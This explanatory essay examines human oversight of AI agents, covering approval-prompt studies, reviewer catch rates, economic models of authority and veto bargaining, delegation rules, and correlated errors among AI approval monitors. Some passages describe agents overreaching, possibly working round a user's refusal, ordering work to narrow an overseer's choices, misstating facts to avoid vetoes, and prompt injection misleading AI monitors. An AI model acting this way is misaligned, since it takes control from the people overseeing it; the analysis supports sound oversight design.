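|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
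| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the last two groups were small enough that the difference between them could be chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the plain ones and found them harder work, which would matter to someone who answers hundreds a day. Half of the requests were harmful, and people probably check more carefully when they keep finding something wrong.

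The same applies to Yan's experiment, where overreach was also common. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and still let 94.1% of the necessary actions go ahead. They were not coding at the same time, and each prompt showed in plain words what the assistant would send, spend or read. They also distinguished between actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

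Putting these rates into the off-switch example gives a rough comparison. The first two rows after the perfect judge assume that the reviewer approves every good action, because Anthropic's test didn't measure how often that happens.

| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Value of asking (acting alone: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 6.00 |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 2.54 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2.20 |
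| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 3.30 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 59.6% | 4.03 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 75.8% | 4.18 |

The people, tasks and dangers differed between the three experiments, so the ranking is only suggestive. But people refuse much more often when there are few requests, bad ones are common and the prompt describes what will happen, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a fixed fact about human attention. Conditions are nearly the opposite when an agent works for hours on a programming project.

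Even a refusal may not stop what the person objects to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was using Codex to find a fault and refused several of its requests. After a while it stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way round the refusal. Users often want the agent to look for another route, but most prompts have only one button for refusing, so users can't use it to indicate whether they mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

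### Is oversight eroding or moving?

People also deliberately stop approving each action as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped.

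These findings could mean that oversight is eroding, as people start by checking each step, get bored, and end up checking almost nothing. Anthropic instead sees a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic thinks the important thing is that people can intervene when it counts, and it advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

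Other researchers have seen programmers work this way. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, identified four kinds of oversight among developers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% also said they let it run with little active monitoring, so for some people, at least some of the time, nothing seems to replace the approvals.

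The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also required approvals by default at the time, so part of the shift may come from people learning to change that setting. Finally, users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other beginners from the start.

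The reasons for interruptions are more informative than their number. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue by themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern the quality and direction of the work. Users usually reject plans for similar reasons. They seem to exercise more judgement over how the agent works than over whether it should take a particular step, although people who delegate a task supposedly give up the first decision and keep the second.

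This fits Anthropic's reading of ordinary steering. It is less reassuring about rare and harmful steps, because a person can interrupt only what she notices in time, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it. People also watch less closely on complex tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones.

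People also miss a lot when they oversee the finished work instead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python used a coding agent to write short programs. Some of the programs contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it and reported their confidence, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

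Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 16.7%, though there were only a few of each. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them. Seeing an obvious failure did seem to make people more careful. When a task with an obvious fault came immediately before one with a hidden fault, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a single success may be enough for people to relax again.

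Software can make a final review more useful by keeping the work reversible until then. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed fewer answers from the user.

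This lets the person accept or refuse a whole session's work in one decision, when she can see its actual effects instead of guessing at them from a command. She still has to check those effects, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often satisfied too soon when they checked. No file system can undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the person before allowing access to sensitive files.

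So oversight seems to be shifting where people guide an agent's work, and weakening where they have to catch a rare harmful step. The non-refundable ticket is an example of the second case, because the manager approves the plan too early to catch the purchase and reviews the bookings too late to stop it. A prompt at the moment of purchase could still help her if it shows that the firm will lose $1,400 if the client cancels, and if she hasn't already clicked through 50 other prompts.

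## When does a right to refuse amount to control?

A manager who approves everything her AI agent asks for may have lost control of it, or the agent may ask only for things she wants. Her approval rate would be the same in both cases. Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, in companies where executives approve subordinates' projects and in towns where voters accept or reject a school budget. In their models, a right to refuse can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending mainly on what the person knows when she decides and what happens if she refuses.

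### Approving without knowing the options

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) examine how someone can have the right to decide (formal authority) without having real authority over the result. Shareholders formally control a company's directors but often have little influence over them, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a principal and a delegate choose among several projects that look alike at first. For the business trip, the projects are possible itineraries. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, which she can raise by working harder. The delegate learns the same with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The delegate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

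If she knows the options, she picks her own favourite, whatever the delegate proposed. If only the delegate knows them, the delegate proposes a favourite and she approves it, because α*B* is better than nothing and a random choice of her own might turn out terribly. If neither knows, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The delegate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the chance that the delegate knows the options and the principal doesn't. In that case, it is reasonable for the principal to approve because, given what she knows, refusing would leave her worse off.

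The formula also gives the value of her formal right to overrule the delegate. Without that right, she would do worse only when both of them know the options, and she would then lose (1 − α)*B*. If nobody's effort changes, the right is therefore worth *Ee*(1 − α)*B*. Suppose α is 0.7, the manager knows the options 10% of the time, and the delegate knows them 90% of the time. The right is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × *B* = 0.027*B*, less than 3% of the value of her best option.

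The principal could learn more, but besides taking her time, in this model that reduces the delegate's effort, because a delegate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good options. If the delegate's favourite option is worth *v* to them, and effort *e* lowers their payoff by *ve*²/2, they choose *e* to maximise (1 − *E*)*ev* − *ve*²/2, which gives *e* = 1 − *E*. The table compares this delegate with one whose *e* stays at 0.9 however often the principal checks, again with α at 0.7.

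| Chance that she knows the options | Delegate decides, if *e* = 1 − *E* | Her benefit | Delegate decides, if *e* stays at 0.9 | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.700*B* | 90% | 0.630*B* |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.667*B* | 81% | 0.667*B* |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.675*B* | 45% | 0.815*B* |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.907*B* | 9% | 0.963*B* |

With the discouraged delegate, a principal who knows the options 50% of the time instead of 10% makes most of the decisions herself, but her payoff barely rises, from 0.667*B* to 0.675*B*. If she never checked, she would get 0.700*B*. Checking beats leaving the delegate alone only when she knows the options more than 57% of the time. More control therefore doesn't always bring better results, and a principal who cares only about results may sensibly give up control.

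### Does an AI agent work less when someone checks it?

The last two columns of the table are more encouraging for oversight. If the delegate's effort doesn't fall, each ten-percentage-point increase in how often the manager knows the options adds 0.037*B*, and a manager who knows them half the time gets 0.815*B*. Aghion and Tirole didn't show that these columns apply to AI agents; that is an inference from the formula. Their delegate works for private benefits, such as perks, experience and a chance to show ability, and loses them when overruled. An AI agent doesn't seem to work for such benefits. How thoroughly it compares flights depends on its training and on the settings someone chose for it.

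Even people don't always work less when a superior checks their proposals. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, note that Apple's designers often described Steve Jobs's constant interventions as motivating. In their model, the delegate looks for an idea and the principal investigates it. If most of the ideas the principal rejects would have hurt the delegate too, more investigation makes the delegate work harder. Aghion and Tirole also point out that checking improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. In their own model, the delegate's effort falls because the principal's knowledge makes the delegate's work redundant.

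Checking could still reduce *e* for an AI. Computing costs money, and a company whose customers choose their own flights half the time might set its agent to search fewer sites. Training could also reduce *e*, because a model rewarded for proposals that people accept may learn to stop at the first acceptable itinerary. The inference therefore seems fairly safe for one trip booked by a finished model, but less safe over several years, as models are retrained and computing prices change.

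The manager's own effort is a bigger problem. In the model, she learns about the options until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the gain, which is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. This gain is small when the agent is both well informed and well aligned. Suppose the burden of learning is *BE*²/2, so she chooses *E* = 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.7 and *e* at 0.9, she knows the options 37% of the time and the agent decides 57% of the time. If a new version of the agent raises both α and *e* to 0.95, she knows the options about 10% of the time and the agent decides 86% of the time. Her benefit rises from 0.77*B* to 0.91*B*. She is better off but has less control, and each step towards this was reasonable.

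Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a related problem, in which an organisation gives a decision either to an employee or to an AI. An organisation that wants the employee to keep learning about the options is more likely to leave the decision with the employee and to invest less in making the AI reliable. A summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling asleep at the wheel. The result shows that keeping people informed involves a trade-off even when the AI is good, though few firms would buy a worse booking agent to keep their managers alert.

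Aghion and Tirole name several circumstances in which the principal knows less. One is overload, because a superior with many subordinates can't learn much about each one's work. They argue that a firm should always be somewhat overloaded, because this convinces employees that nobody will waste their efforts by overruling them. If an AI agent needs no such reassurance, a manager who runs twenty agents loses control of each without getting this benefit. Urgency has a similar effect. When a fare is about to rise, investigating for another hour costs money, so a manager who expects the agent's choice to be good enough does best to approve it without looking. Sharing the benefits usually reduces checking too, because if five partners pay for a trip together, a partner who investigates gets only a fifth of the resulting gain.

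The principal can still keep some control without learning all the options. In the basic model, an uninformed principal's right to refuse gives her no control because the delegate's proposal is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in which one project would cause her a loss and the delegate can prove that a proposal isn't that project. She can then refuse any proposal that comes without proof. Similarly, the manager could refuse any ticket unless the agent shows her the airline's own refund conditions, and she wouldn't need to know which other flights exist. This works only with evidence she can verify, which economists call hard information. The agent's assurance that the ticket is refundable would be soft information, which she would have to take on trust.

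### What happens after a refusal

Knowing the options doesn't help much if every alternative to the agent's proposal is bad. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyses votes in which one body, the agenda setter, makes a single proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law applies, such as last year's budget or no budget. The setter might be a school superintendent who sincerely wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will accept. Cameron and McCarty (2004) treat a subordinate's proposal to a superior as the same kind of bargaining.

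Suppose an overseer wants to spend 100, and dislikes spending 10 too much exactly as much as spending 10 too little. If a refusal leaves her with 40, she is 60 short, so she will accept anything up to 160. If a refusal leaves her with 90, she will accept no more than 110. In general, an overseer who wants *x* and falls back to a lower amount *q* can be pushed up to

*x* + (*x* − *q*) = 2*x* − *q*.

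She has the same right to refuse and the same knowledge in both cases, but the setter can make her overspend by 60 in one and only 10 in the other.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, even though standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve more spending than any of them wants.

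A change in Oregon's school budget rules later provided a test. Before 1987, districts often fell back to little or no spending if voters rejected a proposed budget. From 1987 to 1990, they fell back to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

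Stricter approval rules can therefore backfire. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered a bill to eliminate waste by reviewing every government programme from a base of zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, since few legislators would let an important programme's budget fall to zero, and committees with so many reviews to do might look less closely. OpenAI's rule that a model must stop when its time runs out, until someone confirms a new scope, could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If time runs out when the agent has booked the flights but not the hotel, the manager can renew the task or be left with half a trip, so she will probably renew it on whatever terms the agent suggests.

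Voters have a fallback that the setter can't change, but an AI agent can often change the manager's fallback through the order in which it works. Suppose the trip is worth $3,000 to the firm and the hotel costs $900. If the agent asks about the flight before it books anything, she should refuse any fare above $2,100. If it has already paid for the hotel and can't get the money back, the $900 is gone whatever she decides, and any fare up to $3,000 is better than calling the trip off. The agent may not have planned to limit her choices. It may simply have looked for a hotel first, the sort of detail she left to it. Carey and Everitt's condition that stopping an agent should never leave the person worse off would rule out this order of work. If the agent instead reserves a refundable room and a refundable seat before it proposes anything better, she can refuse the better offer at no cost.

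The same reasoning applies to people who let an agent work and step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The delegate starts without approval, and the principal can reverse the project later at a cost, so she reverses it only when leaving it alone would cost her more. If changing a flight costs $200, a manager who finds an itinerary that would have saved her $150 lets the agent's choice stand.

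A setter who can make many proposals in a row may get her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a setter who adapts each proposal to what the legislature has already passed. The result holds even with sophisticated voters, under a condition on preferences that is met in many settings. A single overseer who judges each proposal correctly is safer, because she accepts only changes that improve the outcome for her. The result is more of a warning for firms in which one person approves the budget, another the travel dates and a third the data sharing, since a proposer may find a different group to support each step.

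A setter who doesn't know what the overseer wants has less power. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find that such a setter often does best to offer a menu of everything between the fallback and the setter's own favourite. If the fallback is 40 and the setter would like 200, an overseer who wants 100 can then choose it. The manager can ask for a menu by telling the agent to show her the range of fares instead of one ticket. But an agent that wanted to spend more than she does, and had learned from hundreds of her past decisions the highest fare she will accept, would have no reason to offer a menu.

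### When a veto makes the proposals worse

A better fallback has always helped the overseer so far, but that changes when the delegate knows what she ought to want and she doesn't. Under veto-based delegation, the delegate proposes a decision, and the principal either approves it or imposes a default. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than giving up control entirely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

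A hotel booking shows why. Suppose the right price for a manager's room is somewhere between $100 and $200 a night, with every price equally likely, and only the agent knows what it is. The agent always prefers to pay $10 more than the right price. If the manager lets it decide, she overpays by $10 every time. Now suppose she can refuse its proposal and get a standard room at $150 instead. If the agent proposes a room at $165, she works out that the right price must be $155. The standard room is closer to that, so she refuses. An agent that expects this won't propose the $165 room. It might offer one at $150, or claim that the area is expensive and offer one at $175. She then learns less about the right price from its proposals, and she can lose more from this than she gains from being able to refuse.

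Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates Dessein's result for cases like this one. If the right decision lies between 0 and 1, the default is *p* and the delegate always wants *b* too much, full delegation is better whenever

*b* ≤ (1 − *p*)/3.

With the default at $150, this limit is about $17, so the manager should let an agent that overspends by $10 choose the room.

Mylovanov then lets the principal, here the manager, choose the default. Her best choice is $190. She approves any lower price, because the right price is then always closer to the proposal than to $190, and refuses any higher one. The default works as a cap, and the agent gains nothing by misreporting. If the manager's losses grow with the square of the error, her average loss is about 13% lower than if she let the agent decide alone.

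The best fallback depends on what the manager knows as well as on what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal's voters know how much they want to spend, so a fallback near that amount protects them without doing harm. The manager doesn't know the right price, so a moderate fallback tempts her to refuse, and the agent learns to avoid refusals by hiding what it knows. That explains the default of $190, which is close to the highest price the agent would ever want and so seems to conflict with Romer and Rosenthal's advice.

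A veto can give the person making a proposal a reason to mislead the person who can refuse it. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, describe a doctor who earns more by treating more and a patient who can only accept or reject the treatment. The doctor recommends too much treatment and misstates the diagnosis so that the patient won't refuse. The patient may lose more from the false diagnosis than from the extra treatment. A travel agent that wanted a sale could do the same by falsely saying that only one seat was left.

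Not everyone agrees that vetoes usually hurt. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that a veto beats full delegation, however large the conflict, if it makes the delegate drop poor proposals they would otherwise have carried out and such proposals are likely enough. Mylovanov suggests that the choice of default explains the disagreement with Dessein. Lubensky and Schmidbauer instead trace it to different assumptions about how often each kind of case arises. If they are right, a firm can't decide from theory alone whether its managers should approve each booking. It has to find out how often the agent would do something bad if nobody could refuse.

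The harm a bad proposal could do matters, as well as how often bad proposals occur. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that a veto can be the best arrangement when the principal is more risk-averse than the delegate about departing from the status quo. A person whose agent proposes deleting a folder is in this position, because she may lose years of work while the agent loses nothing. Her veto therefore matters more here than when the agent proposes a hotel room.

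### Rubber stamps with and without power

A rubber stamp, someone who approves nearly every request, may still be in control. An employee who knows that the boss would refuse a first-class ticket never asks for one, so the boss can approve every trip without reading far. Her power comes from the possibility of refusal, which limits what the employee requests. A rubber stamp lacks this power if she approves requests because she can't tell good ones from bad or has no acceptable alternative, and the delegate then decides.

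An approver can do harm by misjudging how much control her right to refuse gives her. If she has real control but feels useless, she may start refusing good proposals to prove that she matters. An approver without that control may believe she has it and choose her agent carelessly, expecting to catch its mistakes later.

To measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but warn that the count has to allow for self-censorship, since people don't propose what they know will fail. They also suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit. These ideas, and the experiments with planted requests, point to several checks that a firm could make:

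| Check | Powerful rubber stamp | Powerless rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmful request among ordinary ones | She refuses it | She approves it |
| Investigate a few approved decisions thoroughly | They match what she would have chosen | They match what suits the delegate |
| Look at what the delegate considered but didn't propose | It gave up options it preferred because she would have refused them | It gave up only options that it liked less anyway |
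| Remove the approval step in a safe copy of the work | The proposals get worse | The proposals stay the same |

None of these is decisive alone. If nothing changes when the firm removes the approval step, the manager may have been powerless, or the agent may have been doing what she wanted for reasons unrelated to her. A well-trained agent might avoid first-class tickets because its developer taught it to respect budgets. The firm would then get equally good bookings even if the manager never looked at them, but the next version of the model could book differently.

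Choosing not to refuse is also different from being unable to refuse. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. She approves a mediocre hotel, although she knows a better one, so that people keep bringing her ideas. She approves nearly everything, but she could explain which proposals she would have stopped.

The boss can deter bad proposals without catching every one. Suppose an employee gains *G* by slipping one past her and loses *L* if she refuses it, and that she refuses with probability *r*. The employee is deterred if *rL* is greater than (1 − *r*)*G*. If she refuses only 13.6% of bad proposals, like the testers in Anthropic's study, *L* has to be more than six times *G*. An employee who could lose a job over a padded expense claim may well meet this condition, so even an inattentive boss can have considerable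 power over what employees propose.

An AI agent usually has much less to lose. When someone refuses its request, it looks for another way to finish the task or asks again. If a reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful requests and judges each attempt afresh, an agent that gets two attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. Training later models on people's refusals might supply some of the missing deterrence, but one manager's refusals would hardly affect a model that millions of people use. Until there is evidence that an agent holds back because a particular person might refuse, it is safer to assume that her power to refuse protects her only when she uses it.

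### When the delegate is mistaken

The delegates in these models want something for themselves, such as a bigger budget, a perk or a sale. An AI agent may have no such aim and still misread "old branches" or drift from its task over a long session. Some of the results still apply to such an agent, because they don't depend on why a proposal is bad.

Aghion and Tirole's α, for example, measures how much of *B* the principal gets from the delegate's choice, and a misunderstanding can lower it as much as selfishness can. The formula for her benefit therefore still applies when the cause is a misunderstanding, and so does the conclusion that a right to overrule is worth little to someone who doesn't know the options.

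The model is too optimistic about ignorance, however. Aghion and Tirole's delegate admits to not knowing the options and then proposes nothing. An agent that has misread a request doesn't know that it is uninformed, so it proposes something anyway. Suppose its proposal then costs the manager *D*. When she can't check, approving is worth

*e*α*B* − (1 − *e*)*D*.

With *e* at 0.9 and α at 0.7, approving unseen is still sensible if *D* is less than 6.3*B*. If the damage could be greater, she should refuse anything she can't check. The damage from a bad hotel is far below that limit, and the damage from losing a company's only copy of its passwords is probably far above it. So whether a busy person should approve or refuse by default depends on the worst plausible mistake for each request.

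Drift causes a different problem, because α is constant in the model. The manager in the earlier example knew the options only about 10% of the time because her agent was so good. If α falls from 0.95 to 0.5 during a long project, her benefit drops from 0.91*B* to 0.53*B*. At that rate of checking, about ten decisions will pass on average before she looks closely at one. Her trust was justified when she formed it, but she can't tell from the approval step that it no longer is.

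Romer and Rosenthal's result also applies, in a changed form, to an agent that merely makes mistakes. Such an agent won't aim for the most the overseer would accept. But if her fallback is 40, she has reason to approve anything from 40 to 160, so any mistake within that range gets through even if she sees it clearly. If her fallback is 90, only mistakes between 90 and 110 get through. A good fallback therefore protects people against an incompetent agent as well as a greedy one.

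Dessein's argument against vetoes carries over least to AI, since it relies on a delegate who distorts its proposals to avoid refusal. An honest but fallible agent would report the hotel price as accurately as it could, and the manager would lose only time by keeping a veto. But training on human approval could bring the problem back. A model rewarded whenever people said yes might learn which claims about scarce seats win approval, even with no stake in the sale.

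## Which decisions do organisations and laws keep for people?

An office manager can set limits for one agent whose work she knows, but a firm with 200 managers, or a state, has to write rules before anyone knows which bookings, loans or missiles they will cover. Armies and courts had to divide decisions this way long before AI, because officers and employers also give people aims and let them choose the means.

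### Two human precedents

In mission command, a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The approach grew out of the 19th-century Prussian army, whose commanders could no longer see or direct a whole battlefield. Under the US Army's 2019 manual, commanders are to explain the purpose of an operation, its key tasks and the result they want. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy reinforcements can't cross the river. If the enemy starts wading across a mile upstream, the captain should go and block the ford, but would stay at the bridge if the orders hadn't given the reason for holding it.

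Under the manual, this freedom depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which officers acquire through years of training and working together. Subordinates also explain to the commander how they plan to carry out an order before they start. An AI agent has been trained extensively, but not with this manager. She can supply some of the shared understanding by stating the purpose of the trip. If she writes "so that Priya can sign the contract on Tuesday", the agent can infer that a flight landing on Wednesday is useless at any price, but not how likely the client is to cancel.

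OpenAI's rule on scope gives an agent less freedom than the captain has, since the agent must always ask before going further. That seems right for now, because the agent and the manager share little background and the manager is easier to reach than a commander under fire.

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others. To decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, American courts look mainly at whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done. They also consider other facts, such as who supplies the tools. A firm that can tell its travel clerk how to work is generally liable if the clerk negligently injures someone on the job. If the firm instead hires a courier company and specifies only the result, it generally isn't liable for the courier's accidents.

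A firm's liability depends on its right to control the work, even if nobody uses that right. A firm whose managers never look at a clerk's work is still liable for the clerk's negligence. This liability gives the firm a reason to turn its formal authority into real authority.

Purchases follow a different rule. An employee or contractor can commit the firm to a purchase if the firm authorised it. The seller may be able to enforce a purchase made after the firm withdrew its permission, if the seller had no reason to know about the withdrawal. A firm that withdraws permission should therefore also tell the sellers that rely on it.

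AI agents don't fit these categories neatly, because they aren't legal persons. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Treating AI agents as instruments is better for oversight than treating them as contractors, which would let a firm reduce its liability by giving up control over how its agents work.

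### Writing the division down

Most large firms have a schedule of authority for their staff. A clerk might be able to spend $1,000 and a department head $50,000, while only the board can sell a subsidiary. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes a similar record for each AI agent, called a delegation contract, though it isn't a legal agreement. It lists what the agent may do, what it may not do or must leave to a person, the evidence it needs before acting, its financial limits, who can suspend it, and when the firm must approve it again. A named manager answers for it.

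Holmström wants this in writing because an agent can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it. In his example, an agent drafts replies to customers' billing questions and a clerk sends them. Then someone adds a one-click "send" button, or lets the agent close routine cases. Each change saves time, and eventually the agent speaks for the company without anyone having approved it. Its success at drafting is weak evidence that it can do the next step, since an agent that handles invoice questions well may mishandle a customer who mentions hardship. Holmström therefore treats reading an account, drafting a reply, sending it and waiving a fee as separate permissions.

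The billing desk is an illustration, and Holmström reports no trial of these contracts in a company. But his template is easy to adapt. A rule for the trip agent might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Book travel that a manager has requested, so that the traveller can attend a named meeting |
| **The agent decides** | Which refundable seats and rooms to book, up to $2,000 each and $4,000 for the whole trip |
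| **The manager decides** | Any cost the firm couldn't recover, any change of dates, any membership or renewal, and any personal data for a company not on the firm's list |
| **Nobody may delegate** | Raising the agent's limits, or using another employee's login |
| **Evidence with each question** | The seller's own refund terms, the amount the firm would lose by cancelling, and a refundable alternative |
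| **If nobody answers** | The agent doesn't go ahead |
| **Owner** | The office manager, or the finance director when she is away |
| **Stopping** | Either of them, or the traveller, can stop the agent. It makes no further bookings and lists the existing ones with their cancellation deadlines |
| **Renewal** | Every six months, and after any change of model, tool or booking site |
| **Check on approvals** | Each quarter, the finance director investigates five approved bookings |

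The agent can book an ordinary trip at refundable fares without asking the manager. If it finds the $1,400 non-refundable ticket and a refundable one at $1,700, it has to ask her. The refundable ticket costs the firm 1,700 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the client cancels, so the non-refundable ticket is the better choice only if *p* is below about 18%. The manager can estimate *p* and the agent can't, which is a good reason to leave this decision to her. The agent is better placed to choose between two refundable hotels.

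The rule also covers giving a passport number to an unknown site, booking an extra hotel night and buying the $99 membership, if the agent or a reviewer recognises them. "No answer means no" will sometimes cost money, because a fare can rise while the manager is in a meeting.

The sample rule requires approval to be renewed when the model changes, because a booking service can switch models without asking the manager. Holmström would also have the firm approve an agent again if people start overruling it more often or less often than before. A change in that rate doesn't show what went wrong, so the rule has the finance director look at actual bookings.

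Rules for stopping an agent are harder to write than they look. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a digital identity association, Bucci and Lu note that someone can withdraw an agent's authority while the agent is using it. If the manager cancels at noon and the agent confirmed the purchase a fraction of a second earlier, the firm needs to have already decided whether the purchase goes through. Bucci and Lu also warn against checking an agent's authority only at the start of a session. Ibrahim and Li's checks at every request would avoid this problem.

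### Who can change the rule?

A limit does little if the person it binds can remove it whenever it gets in the way. A white paper by Michael Schrage, summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a finance chief preparing for a call with investors. The finance chief wants to question every assumption, but at midnight wants seventeen open decisions settled before going home. An agent told to "clear the queue" serves the wish to finish at the expense of the wish to question assumptions. Schrage proposes an "Agent Charter" that lists what an agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. He would also hold back a proposed decision until someone has reviewed it and the reasons for it.

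Rules that reserve decisions for people won't help much if the employees using an agent can change them. Both Claude Code and Codex let administrators restrict which approval modes employees can use, so a firm can forbid the mode in which an agent never asks for approval. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 experts ranked permission frameworks that organisations can govern by policy third in importance. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, though independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

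Central control leaves the manager responsible for the trip but no longer able to choose how much her agent may do. Part of her authority over delegation has moved to the IT department, which knows less about travel. A sensible compromise is to let her tighten the firm's limits but not loosen them.

The firm also controls only its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. If a booking site's AI sales agent invents a shortage of seats, the firm can't suspend that agent. It can only restrict what its own agent may accept, for instance by not letting it treat the sales agent's claims as evidence.

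### Why two AI approvers are worth less than two people

Organisations often require two people for especially costly decisions. One clerk prepares a payment and another approves it, so that neither can steal or make an expensive mistake alone. Accountants call this separation of duties. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Microsoft's guidance for companies already describes an equivalent in financial services, in which one AI agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

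The protection depends on the two approvers making different mistakes. If each misses a share *p* of bad requests and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The reviewer that Anthropic tested in March missed 17% of overeager actions. Two such reviewers would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, they would miss 10%, and if they always missed the same actions, the second would add nothing. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites research in which language models gave the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Models also often see the same evidence. If three models judge a payment from the same invoice email, a hidden instruction in it could mislead all three.

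A person and a model don't fail independently either. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers stopped only about 5% of those that automated review had let through, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands the model missed were apparently hard for people to catch too. Two human approvers can also both miss a problem if each assumes that the other has checked. But two people usually have different experience and sources, and each can lose their job over a bad approval.

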